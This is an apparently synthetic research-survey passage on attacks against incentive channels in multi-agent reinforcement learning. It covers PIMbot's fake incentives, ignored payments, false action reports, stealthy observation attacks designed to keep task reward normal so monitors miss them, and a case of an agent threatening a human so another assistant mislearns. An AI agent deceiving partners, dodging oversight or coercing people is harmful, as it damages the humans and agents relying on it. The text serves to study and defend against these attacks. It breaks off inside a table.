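# Adversarial manipulation of learned incentives in multi-agent reinforcement learning: threat models and an attack taxonomy

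## How do learning agents pay one another?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, share an environment, and each learns from its own rewards while the others are learning too. Agents trained this way often fail to cooperate, even when all of them would gain from it. One remedy is to let them reward each other. An agent sends another agent a number, called an incentive, which the recipient adds to its own reward, and this changes what the recipient learns. The route by which the incentive reaches the recipient's learning process is called an incentive channel.

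*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which each agent learns for itself what rewards to give the others. All the agents in that paper were honest. A dishonest agent could use the same channel to distort what its partners learn, and *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose name stands for Policy and Incentive Manipulation, presents a set of attacks that do this. Understanding these attacks requires knowing how the rewards work when every agent is honest.

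### Policies, returns and shared environments

An agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. Here the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters θ.

Play comes in episodes, each with a start and an end. From any step t, the agent's return is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

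Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates discounting with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The return includes only rewards from the current episode, and this limit causes most of the problems with payments.

Most of this work uses policy gradient as the learning rule. After an episode, the algorithm shifts θ in the direction that makes each chosen action more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. A negative return reverses the shift, making the action less probable. Over many episodes, the expected return rises, at least towards a local maximum.

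A Markov game is the usual formal model of several agents in one environment, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it in full. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent's return therefore depends on every agent's policy, and those policies keep changing as the agents learn. The extrinsic reward is the reward that comes from the environment, before other agents add or subtract anything.

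### Two games that defeat selfish learners

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and Yang and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
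| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs and splits the motive for defecting into greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (0 instead of −1). Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector (−3 instead of −2). Both equal 1 here, so defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. If both players defect, however, each gets −2, whereas each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. In the iterated version, they play repeatedly, and each sees what both did in the previous round.

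Yang and colleagues designed the other game, Escape Room, to study incentives. ER(N, M) has N agents, and M of them must pull a lever before another can leave through a door. Each agent is at one of three places: the start, the lever or the door. Staying put earns 0. If fewer than M agents are at the lever or on their way to it, an agent that moves loses 1. If at least M are, an agent that goes to the door, or is already there, gets +10. The lever-pullers still lose 1 each when the escape succeeds. The episode ends when an agent leaves by the door, or after five steps.

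The best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9 in ER(2,1) and 10 − 2 = 8 in ER(3,2). The agent at the door collects 10, while the agent at the lever is left with −1. Ordinary policy-gradient learners trained only on extrinsic rewards either never moved from the start or went greedily to the door, and their collective return was negative. In principle, the agent at the door could make the lever worth pulling by giving the other agent more than 1. If it gave 2, it would still net 8.

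### Why a "give reward" action learns poorly

The obvious way to let agents reward one another is to make sending a reward one of their actions. An agent could then stay, move or send a reward, and it would learn through policy gradient when sending one is worthwhile.

Agents trained with policy gradient mostly don't learn to pay one another. Suppose that in ER(2,1) the first agent sends 2 to the second whenever the second pulls the lever. The payment adds to the second agent's return, and after the episode its policy shifts slightly towards the lever. The second agent needs many such updates, spread over many episodes, before it pulls the lever reliably. But the first agent's return covers a single episode, so it includes the cost of that episode's payment and no benefit from the later change in behaviour that the payment helps cause. When that change arrives, policy gradient can't credit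 it to payments made many episodes earlier.

Yang and colleagues let policy-gradient agents send gifts in Escape Room. Some agents could send only a fixed amount, set at 2, 1.5 or 1.1, while others could choose any amount up to a maximum. Both kinds of agent sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely from run to run. Yang and colleagues also added gift actions to LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an older method from 2018 for influencing other learners, and it too succeeded only some of the time.

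### How LIO learns what to pay

A LIO agent has an ordinary policy, with parameters θ, and a separate incentive function, with parameters η. The incentive function takes the agent's own observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and produces one number for each of those agents. These numbers are the payments, which recipients cannot refuse. Every agent can both give and receive payments.

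Training runs in a loop. The agents first play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions. At each step, recipient j's total reward is

total reward of j = extrinsic reward of j + the sum of payments to j from all other agents.

Each recipient then makes a normal policy-gradient update on that total:

θⱼ′ = θⱼ + β · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Gₜ

Here β is the learning rate, π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken, and Gₜ is the return computed from total rewards, including payments. The update does not distinguish payments from environment rewards. Because the giver's parameters η determine the payments included in Gₜ, the recipient's new parameters θⱼ′ are a function of η.

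LIO exploits that dependence. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies, and giver i's extrinsic return in it, Jᵢ, depends on how the recipients now behave. The chain rule of calculus then connects the giver's payments to its own later reward:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θⱼ′/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ · ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ′

The factor ∂θⱼ′/∂ηᵢ measures how a slightly different payment would have changed what j learned, and ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ′ measures how that change in j's policy would alter i's return. The giver multiplies the two factors, sums the products over all recipients, and moves ηᵢ in the resulting direction. The agents then keep their new policies and incentive functions and repeat the loop. The calculation captures the delayed effect that the "give reward" action misses because it spans two episodes with a learning step in between.

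An agent that could give rewards without penalty could give them for no purpose. LIO therefore subtracts a penalty from the incentive function's objective, equal to a weight α times the discounted sum of the sizes of all rewards given in the first episode. If α is too high, these rewards shrink to zero before either agent has had time to learn what they do, a problem that Yang and colleagues left open.

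In LIO, the cost of paying other agents counts only in training the incentive function. The policy's training leaves it out, on the argument that the policy does not decide the payments and should not be penalized for them. The giver's own reward in the game therefore stays the same however much it pays. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) objects that such payments add reward to the group instead of moving it from one member to another, which changes the game to some extent. The objection seems right, because the recipient gains reward that the giver does not lose.

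The method also requires the giver to know a lot about the recipients. In its ideal form, the giver knows their exact parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the other's policy from the actions it has seen and differentiates through an imagined update. Each agent must still know the other's observations and individual rewards, and that the other learns by reinforcement learning.

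### The condition for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 η(C) for cooperating and η(D) for defecting, and let θ now stand for agent 2's probability of cooperating.

If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gets −1 + η(C) from cooperating and 0 + η(D) from defecting. If agent 1 defects, the two figures are −3 + η(C) and −2 + η(D). Subtract, and in both cases cooperating is better than defecting by η(C) − η(D) − 1. Agent 1's own behaviour drops out, and agent 2's exact gradient step is

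θ′ = θ + β/(1 − γ) · (η(C) − η(D) − 1)

Agent 2 learns to cooperate more when agent 1 pays it over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. With no payments, agent 2 cooperates less at every step until it always defects. If agent 1 pays 1.5 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting, the difference is 1.3, and agent 2 cooperates more. Paying 1.5 for both has the same effect as paying nothing, because only the difference between the payments matters in this calculation.

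As the giver, agent 1 gains 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates instead of defecting. Its payoff rises from −3 to −1 if agent 1 cooperated, and from −2 to 0 if agent 1 defected. Each gradient update therefore raises η(C) and lowers η(D) by equal amounts. Once η(C) − η(D) exceeds 1, agent 2's policy starts to shift towards cooperation. By symmetry, agent 2's incentives have the same effect on agent 1. Yang and colleagues use this argument to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

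The proof assumes exact gradients and players with no memory of earlier rounds. It also leaves out the cost of paying, and Yang and colleagues set the cost weight α to zero in their experiment on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. That result is therefore evidence that the agents can find payments that work when paying costs them nothing. The agents did face a cost in the other two games.

### What honest LIO agents achieved

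Yang and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Room experiments 20 times each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, after 60,000 episodes of five rounds, two LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per round, which is what two steady cooperators get. (When one LIO agent faced an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate and itself defected.)

In Escape Room, the collective return came close to the maximum, which is 9 in ER(2,1) and 8 in ER(3,2). The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly, and standard LIO reached the optimum with five agents and three lever-pullers as well. The agents settled into fixed roles. Agents that ended up at the lever had been paid for pulling it and paid almost nothing for other actions. By the end, the agents at the door received very little, because the lever-pullers had learned that paying them brought no benefit. In a single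 run that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the agent at the door did not have to pay in every episode. They suggest that its partner's policy already favoured the lever strongly enough, so a payment's effect on the recipient's policy can last after the payment stops.

The hardest test was Cleanup, a game on a small grid with a river on one side and apples on the other. An agent gets +1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and past a threshold they stop growing. Each episode begins with waste above the threshold and no apples, so an agent has to clean the river before any can grow. Cleaning gives no reward, and an agent can do it only from the river side, which leaves the apples to others.

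On 7×7 and 10×10 grids, two LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. They gathered far more than ordinary learners, which cleaned the river and then competed for the apples, and more than agents with a built-in penalty for unequal rewards. They also approached the score of a pair trained centrally to optimise the joint reward directly. These averages come from only five runs, so they are less reliable than those for Escape Room.

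Yang and colleagues also tested which actions the apple-collecting agent paid for by pairing it, at intervals during training, with three scripted partners: one that cleaned successfully, one that fired its cleaning beam and missed, and one that only moved about in the river. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it paid the successful cleaner significantly more than the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was paying for misses as well. Their explanation is that its real partner had stopped missing by then, so the incentive function no longer had examples of misses to help it maintain the distinction. Around episode 30,000, one agent also stopped cleaning for a while, which they attribute to payments for the wrong actions, so payments can mislead a recipient even when no agent intends it.

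### Learned incentives since 2020

Later work has mostly treated LIO as a method to improve on. Altmann and colleagues scaled and shifted the rewards during training while preserving the structure of the dilemma. They used four schedules: steady growth, exponential decay, sudden jumps and a damped wave. LIO held up in a four-player coin-collecting game, but its cooperation deteriorated significantly in the other games. The arithmetic of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why. If every payoff is ten times larger, the gap between the two payments has to exceed 10 instead of 1, so an incentive function that has learned the old gap pays far too little. In the original experiment on this game, no payment could exceed 3. Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, replaces the learned incentive function with an exchange of reward differences between agents, so the incentives grow or shrink with the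 payoffs.

Other designs change who gives up reward. In the method of Kong and colleagues, an agent gives away a share of its own reward, with more going to partners whose actions it estimates have helped it, so the transfers leave the group's total reward unchanged. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces payments with fines. The fine grows with the estimated severity of the defection, and a larger fine also takes more from the reward the punisher's own policy learns from. If past fines have not reduced a partner's defections, the punisher fines it less often.

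Later work has also made progress on the most awkward part of LIO, the need to differentiate through another agent's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides methods for influencing other learners into those that build the opponent's update into the agent's own learning rule, as LOLA does, and those that learn from experience how their behaviour changes the opponent over many updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, needed neither. They trained agents on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against another learner and half the time against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without telling them which they faced. The agents learned to infer their opponent's strategy within an episode and adapt to it, and two such learners ended up cooperating. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies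 or revealed the opponent's identity, the agents defected. The experiment therefore achieved LIO's goal of cooperation, but without payments between agents.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 on their own. The average rose to 0.80 when they could propose and vote on contracts that attached payments to particular actions. These payments are true transfers, and the players know the terms before they act. Because the models' parameters stay fixed, a contract changes only the choice a model makes in that game, whereas a payment in LIO changes the recipient's policy, and that change carries into later episodes.

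## What does the channel take on trust, and who could abuse it?

LIO's results depend on every agent running the method as written. According to the 2026 PIMbot paper, an extended version of the 2023 attack work, earlier incentive methods such as LIO usually assume honest participants. This assumption matters a lot in LIO because most of the rules that keep payments reasonable are in the paying agent's own program, which a dishonest agent can change.

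### What LIO takes on trust

The incentive function is a neural network whose last layer limits the size of each reward an agent gives. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, produces one output for each other agent, and the network multiplies that output by a constant, R_max. Yang and colleagues set R_max to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, so that a reward could outweigh whatever an agent loses by cooperating. An honest agent in Escape Room therefore can't give more than 2 or less than 0.

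But the recipient's half of the algorithm doesn't use R_max. If a giver replaced its last layer and sent 50, or −50, the recipient would add that to its reward and learn from the result. Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute the success of their fake incentives to this missing sanity check. Their experiments also suggest that the range is easy to change. In some Escape Room runs, honest agents sent negative incentives, which the original last layer can't produce, to push an idle attacker into acting.

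Recipients also cannot refuse an incentive, since the algorithm has no step between its arrival and its use. Yang and colleagues raise this as an open question and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judges the other agents' behaviour. Givers assume that recipients learn from the incentives they receive. In the decentralised version, the giver's imagined update assumes that the recipient always responds, so the giver's estimate is wrong if the real recipient leaves incentives out of its reward, as in PIMbot's partial communication.

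The penalty for giving rewards is the easiest rule to break. In Escape Room, its weight α was 1 and the discount factor was 0.99. A giver that hands out 2 at each of the five steps of a full-length episode loses 9.8 from its objective, about as much as a successful exit is worth. At 50 per step, it would lose 245, more than any reward in the game could offset. But the other agents never see this calculation, so a dishonest giver can delete the penalty and give rewards without losing anything. Even honest agents faced almost no penalty in Cleanup, where α was 0.0001. Yang and colleagues mention budget constraints as an alternative, but a budget that the giver enforces on itself would have the same weakness.

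LIO also relies on information about the other agents' actions. At every step in Escape Room, the agents commit to their actions and disclose them before the incentive functions compute the rewards. In a simulation, the disclosed action is the real one, but nothing would guarantee that with separate robots. A robot could announce that it was going to the lever, collect a reward of up to 2, and go to the door instead. The other agents can see all the positions, so they would discover the lie one step later, but LIO has no way to take a reward back. In Cleanup, the incentive function receives a list of the agents that fired their cleaning beams and has to infer from the image whether a beam hit any waste. It can get this wrong, as it did for the apple-collecting agent that ended up rewarding misses.

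To calculate which incentives would help its partners cooperate, an honest agent needs a good model of how they learn. An attacker with the same model can just as easily calculate which incentives would do the most damage.

Finally, nothing in a giver's objective protects the recipient. The LIO agent exploited an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma without breaking any rule. The pair's joint extrinsic reward settled near −3 per round, and nearly all of that loss fell on the ordinary learner. In their paper's broader impact statement, Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from misusing the incentive function to exploit others. They suggest looking for answers in research on reward tampering, where agents interfere with the process that determines their reward.

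### Who the attacker is

A threat model sets out an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective, as *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) does for its attacker. For incentive channels, it helps to split capability into position, timing and budget.

An attacker that belongs to the group doesn't have to break into anything, because the other agents accept its incentives by design. PIMbot's attackers are all members. An outsider has to intervene between the agents, or between an agent and its environment. The attacker in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an outsider that changes both the actions the agents take and the rewards they receive. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which the attacks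 come from agents of a neutral party that share an environment with their victims.

Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the victim's internals, grey-box if the attacker knows some of them, and black-box if the attacker knows none. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks three kinds of access from most to least plausible: the agents' observations alone, observations matched with actions, and the policy's weights. Earlier black-box attacks on trained teams mostly needed matched observations and actions, because the attacker used them to train a stand-in for the victim's policy. In the 2025 method, the attacker instead trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the other agents' observations.

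A member of a LIO group starts near the top of this scale because LIO requires givers to know so much. A crude attack, such as sending a reward far larger than any in the game, requires only a rough idea of how large the game's rewards are. The neutral-party attack doesn't require knowing the victims' reward function either. Its agents receive a large reward at the last step if the victims fail their mission and nothing if the victims complete it.

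*Efficient Adversarial Attacks* proves that in some games an outsider that changes only rewards, or only actions, can't mount an attack that is both successful and efficient, even with full knowledge (white-box access). The paper therefore combines the two kinds of change.

**Timing.** LIO payments work by altering the recipient's next update, so an attack through them must happen while the recipient is learning. The damage can last longer because the altered policy remains. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates poisoning during training from attacks on a finished policy. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveys only attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning at the time of use, which leaves out the stage when LIO's incentives take effect. Agents that keep learning after deployment are exposed to both poisoning and attacks at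 the time of use.

An attacker may want more reward for itself, or it may want the group to fail even if the attacker also loses reward. The 2026 PIMbot paper covers both aims. The outside attacker in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks* wants the agents to learn a policy or maximise a reward function that it has chosen. Many attackers also want to avoid detection. Zhu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the team's task reward falls by no more than a set tolerance, so that someone monitoring only that reward has little reason to investigate.

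**Budget.** Without some limit on the attacker, almost any learning system looks hopeless. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks* adds up all the changes to actions and rewards and treats the total as the attack's cost. Zhu and colleagues limit the number of agents the attacker compromises and how far it can distort what each one observes. They prove an upper bound on the extra safety cost, their measure of how badly the team breaks its safety limits. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only in proportion to the size of the distortion. Going from two compromised agents to four therefore quadruples the bound, while doubling the distortion only doubles it. (The actual harm can be well below the bound.)

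For an incentive channel, the natural budget is the total incentive an attacker can give. The attacker in the 2026 PIMbot paper has such a budget, and if it exceeds it, its incentives drop to zero until the next episode. But the attacker's own program enforces this limit, so it doesn't protect the group. To be protected, a LIO group would need a limit that the attacker couldn't remove.

### A taxonomy by channel

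The table groups attacks by the route through which the attacker influences what happens.

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Who can do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentives sent** | The size or sign of its payments, or the behaviour they reward | Any member, as a giver | Fake incentives: Nikkhoo and colleagues had the attacker send a constant payment larger than any reward in the game |
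| **Incentives received** | Whether it learns from the payments it gets | Any member, as a recipient | Partial communication: the attacker pays others but ignores their payments |
| **Own actions** | Its moves in the environment | Any member | The attacker stays idle in Escape Room, or learns to minimise its own reward |
| **Reports about oneself** | The actions, observations or rewards it declares | Any member whose declarations the others can't check in time | An agent announces that it will pull the lever, collects the payment and goes to the door |
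| **Reward signal, from outside** | The reward on its way to the learner | An outsider with access to the learner's rewards | Reward poisoning: the attacker changes rewards so that agents learn a policy it has chosen |
| **Messages and observations** | What an agent hears or sees before it acts | An outsider that intercepts messages or sensor data, or a member that sends false messages | The attacker slightly alters the messages that reach one agent |
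| **Human feedback** | The behaviour of a person from whom another agent learns its reward | Any agent that can influence that person | An agent threatens a person, whose assistant then can't learn what the person wants |

PIMbot covers incentives sent, incentives received and the attacker's own actions. The lever example is hypothetical, but LIO's order of play would allow it wherever agents report their own actions.

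### Altered messages and observations

Agents in many multi-agent systems send each other messages to share information and coordinate. Each message is an input to the recipient's policy, so altering it can change the recipient's next action even if the recipient has stopped learning. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied an attacker that intercepts some of the messages sent to a single agent and changes them slightly. They distinguish this from injecting new messages. They give the attacker full knowledge of the system to examine the worst case.

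Making the victim change its action is often not enough to harm the team. Suppose an agent expects a return of 10 from turning left, 9.9 from turning right and 2 from stopping. The usual attack tries to make the agent do anything other than turn left, but if the agent turns right instead, the team loses almost nothing. Standen and colleagues tried two alternatives. One pushes the agent towards the action it rates worst, here stopping, which does more harm but is harder to bring about. The other weights each action in proportion to how far its expected return falls below the best, which spreads the effort over all the harmful actions instead of relying on the worst one. In this example, stopping would get about 99% of the weight and turning right about 1%.

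The attacker also has to choose which messages to change. Standen and colleagues measured how sensitive the attacker's objective was to small changes in each incoming message, then altered the most influential messages. They used the same measure to choose which agent to attack and when. In navigation, predator–prey and traffic-junction tasks, choosing messages this way had an effect similar to or greater than choosing them at random in almost every scenario. The full set of methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios, a fairly modest gain for an attacker that knows everything about the system.

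Zhu and colleagues attacked observations instead. Their targets were teams trained to complete a task while keeping a measure of danger below a limit. The attacker compromises a random subset of agents and adds a small distortion to what each of them observes. It works in two stages:

1. It looks for actions by the compromised agents that would cause the most danger, assuming that the honest agents respond in the way that best limits it. (The calculation allows the honest agents only small adjustments.)
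2. It searches for distortions, within the permitted size, that bring the compromised agents' policies as close as possible to choosing those actions.

In tests on several environments and algorithms, the attack raised safety costs more than earlier observation attacks did, and the teams still earned about their normal task reward. Zhu and colleagues argue that safety training can itself create a vulnerability, because agents that rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable. The result also weakens the case for using reward to detect attacks, since a team can earn normal reward while repeatedly breaking its safety limits.

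Neither experiment involved incentives, but in LIO an outsider that distorted an honest giver's observations could make the giver reward the wrong behaviour without tampering directly with the reward.

### Manipulating the human behind another agent

In reward learning, an agent infers its reward function from human behaviour instead of receiving one from its designers. In a group, one agent can therefore change what another learns by manipulating the person the other is learning from. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses a hypothetical game about vaccines to describe the problem.

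The game has two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant with a shared reward:

R = θ·N₁ + (1 − θ)·N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of type 1 and type 2 vaccines produced, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the team's human prefers type 1. Each human knows their own θ, but the assistants don't. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human then does best to give in and provide no truthful feedback, so their assistant fails to learn what they want.

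Ward and colleagues propose a remedy called the shared value prior, an assumption built into the assistants that the two humans' values of θ differ by less than some small number ε. They find that the threat stops being worthwhile if ε is at most 1/18. Making 90 of type 1 is worth 90θ, while making 50 of each is always worth 50, so specialising in type 1 is better only if θ is above 5/9. Suppose the threatening assistant's human prefers type 1 (θ above 1/2) and the other human prefers type 2 (θ below 1/2). If their values differ by less than 1/18, the first human's θ must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9, so making 50 of each is better. The assistant can work this out only if the other human answers truthfully, so a threat would destroy information that the assistant can use.

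In a longer informal account under the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence a target's action in a way that leaves the target worse off. He also proves, more generally, that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what that person wants, then the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. An observer that can't tell whether manipulation has taken place has a similar problem, because it doesn't know whether to treat the behaviour as evidence.

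Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment that the shared value prior is a temporary solution at best. An assistant's reason not to manipulate the other human weakens as it learns about its own reward, and disappears once it has learned all it can, because it then gains nothing more from watching them. This objection seems decisive against relying on the prior alone. Ward had already listed the same drawback, and he replied that he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior, though he thought it was the right type of solution. If the assumption of shared values is false, it might also cause the teams to misread each other.

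These attacks would also get past any check on payments, because the manipulating agent sends nothing to the other assistant. That assistant learns the wrong reward from a person it has good reason to trust.

### Where the classes overlap

Many attacks involve more than one channel. A fake incentive, for example, changes the reward that another agent learns from, so it is also reward poisoning. An outsider has to break into the reward signal to do this, but a member can use a channel that the recipient already accepts. Checking the sender's identity could stop an outsider from posing as a member, but it wouldn't stop a real member from sending a harmful incentive.

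An agent's actions also affect the incentives it receives, because givers respond to what it does. Nikkhoo and colleagues note that an agent minimising its own reward will choose actions that lead others to give it smaller incentives. False reports have a similar effect. The attacker changes only what it declares, but honest agents then reward it for something it hasn't done.

Partial communication fits least well into the usual categories. Wu and colleagues classify attacks on reinforcement learning by whether the attacker alters the state, the action, the reward or the model. An agent that ignores incoming payments alters only the reward it learns from. It may still send others exactly the incentives an honest agent would, in which case someone inspecting the payments it sends would find nothing wrong. Their scheme would also group a fake incentive from a member with a reward changed by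 an outsider, even though the two call for different defences.

Classifying attacks by channel is a better guide to defence than classifying them by aim, because the channel identifies where a check would have to go. The same channel can serve private gain or sabotage, and the other agents can't observe an attacker's aim directly. Classifying by aim would still show what symptoms to look for. Partial communication and false reports of work would both count as attempts at private gain, where the attacker should tend to earn more than its partners. Oversized constant payments, idling and reversed objectives would mostly count as sabotage, which should appear as a fall in the group's success, possibly with the attacker losing reward too.

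## What happens when an agent floods others with fake incentives?

PIMbot's fake incentive is the crudest way to abuse LIO's incentives. The attacker ignores its learned incentive function and sends every other agent the same reward C at every step, whatever they do. Nikkhoo and colleagues want C to be far larger than the recipient's extrinsic reward and any honest incentives, and they set it to 50 in Escape Room. That is five times the reward for escaping and 25 times the most an honest LIO agent can give.

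They built Escape Room in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with simulated TurtleBot3 robots as the agents. They kept LIO's original training settings and ran each environment 10 times. The group sometimes escaped during the first 1,800 or so episodes, while the agents were exploring. The success rate then collapsed to a final level that the 2026 PIMbot paper describes as near zero. Honest LIO groups needed about 14,000 episodes to converge in ER(4,2) and 20,000 in ER(2,1), so the early escapes under attack probably happened by chance. The 2026 paper reports the same payment and the same 1,800 episodes, which suggests that both papers describe one set of runs.

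The collapse seems real, but the published explanation for it doesn't hold up. Nikkhoo and colleagues argue that because C dwarfs everything else, the recipient's total reward is roughly C whatever it does. Its objective therefore stops changing, its gradient becomes zero, and it neither updates its policy nor explores. (The 2026 paper softens this to a gradient of approximately zero.)

### A frozen policy would keep escaping

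If the recipients' gradients were zero from the start, their policies would stay untrained, and untrained agents choose more or less at random. If every agent, including the attacker, picks one of the three places with equal probability at each step, the chance in ER(2,1) that one agent picks the lever while the other picks the door is 2/9. Over five steps, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (7/9)⁵, or about 72%. The same calculation gives 79% for ER(4,2) and 22% for ER(4,3). Frozen agents would keep escaping at about these rates, so a fall to nearly zero means that the policies changed.

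Fake incentives wouldn't stop exploration either. LIO agents take some of their actions at random, regardless of what they have learned. In the two-player Escape Room, Yang and colleagues lowered this share from 50% to 10% over the first 1,000 episodes, on a fixed schedule that incentives can't alter.

A gradient measures how the expected return changes when the policy changes, so it depends on the differences between the rewards for different actions, not on the size of the rewards. The argument for a zero gradient is wrong because rounding every total to 50 removes these differences, while the learning algorithm uses the unrounded totals.

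In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, only the difference between the incentives for cooperating and defecting affects the recipient's exact update, so adding 50 to both does not change that update. A recipient with no other incentives would still learn to defect at the same speed.

The same holds for policy gradient in any game whose episodes have a fixed length. At step t, a constant payment adds some amount Bₜ to the return. Bₜ depends on how many steps remain but not on the action the agent takes. Its average contribution to the update is Bₜ multiplied by

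Σₐ π(a | o) · ∇log π(a | o) = Σₐ ∇π(a | o) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The payment therefore doesn't change the expected gradient.

Programmers often use this fact when they subtract a number called a baseline from the return before each update, which can steady learning without changing the average direction. A constant payment is a baseline with the wrong sign. In a one-step game, receiving an extra 50 is the same as subtracting a baseline of −50.

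### Each update becomes much noisier

An unchanged average doesn't make the payment harmless, since an agent never sees the average. It learns from the episodes it happens to play.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a single parameter θ raises the probability of the better action. Before multiplying by the learning rate, its update to θ is +0.5 after the better action and 0 after the worse one, for an average of +0.25. Adding 50 to both rewards changes the update to +25.5 after the better action and −25 after the worse one. The average is still +0.25, but the spread around it is about 100 times larger. Whichever action the agent takes, it becomes much more likely to take that action again.

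Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They studied it in a problem with the same two rewards, 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, which has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards. They ran 100 agents at each of three learning rates, using natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the policy is nearly certain. Between 5% and 22% of the agents settled on the worse action, with more failures at higher learning rates. An agent that picks the worse action a few times in a row can become so sure of it that it almost never tries the other one.

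Chung and colleagues found something similar in a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the furthest room. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. They shifted the whole return here, not the reward at each step, so longer episodes brought no extra benefit. Noise and early commitment alone can therefore make an agent fail at a task.

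*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It shows that a baseline has no effect when gradients are exact. When the agent learns from samples, subtracting the policy's average reward makes the updates less aggressive and keeps the best action's probability from vanishing. In a one-step problem, that baseline would cancel a constant payment, because the average and each reward would rise by the same 50.

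LIO agents in Escape Room lack this protection because Yang and colleagues trained them with plain policy gradient and no baseline. The agents get a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, but its weight of 0.01 was chosen for a game where the largest reward was 10. Returns in the hundreds would probably outweigh it.

Noise may not explain the whole collapse, however. For plain policy gradient, which LIO uses, Chung and colleagues prove that an agent choosing between two actions converges to the better one whatever the baseline, although this may take very long. Their experiments with plain policy gradient also showed weaker effects in some settings, and small learning rates reduced the effect further. LIO's learning rate in Escape Room was small, at 0.0001. At that rate, a return of 245 has a weight of about 0.025 in the update, compared with 0.001 for a return of 10. The agents would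 still learn noisily, but they might not commit to the wrong action within 1,800 episodes.

### In Escape Room, the payment rewards never finishing

An Escape Room episode ends early if any agent leaves by the door, so an agent that receives a reward of 50 per step then misses the reward for the remaining steps.

Over a full episode of five steps, the discounted payments are worth

50 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ 245

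The table compares the recipient's return in three cases, leaving out payments from honest agents.

| What happens | Return without the attack | Return with 50 per step |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient stays put for all five steps | 0 | 245 |
| The recipient pulls the lever and another agent escapes at once | −1 | 49 |
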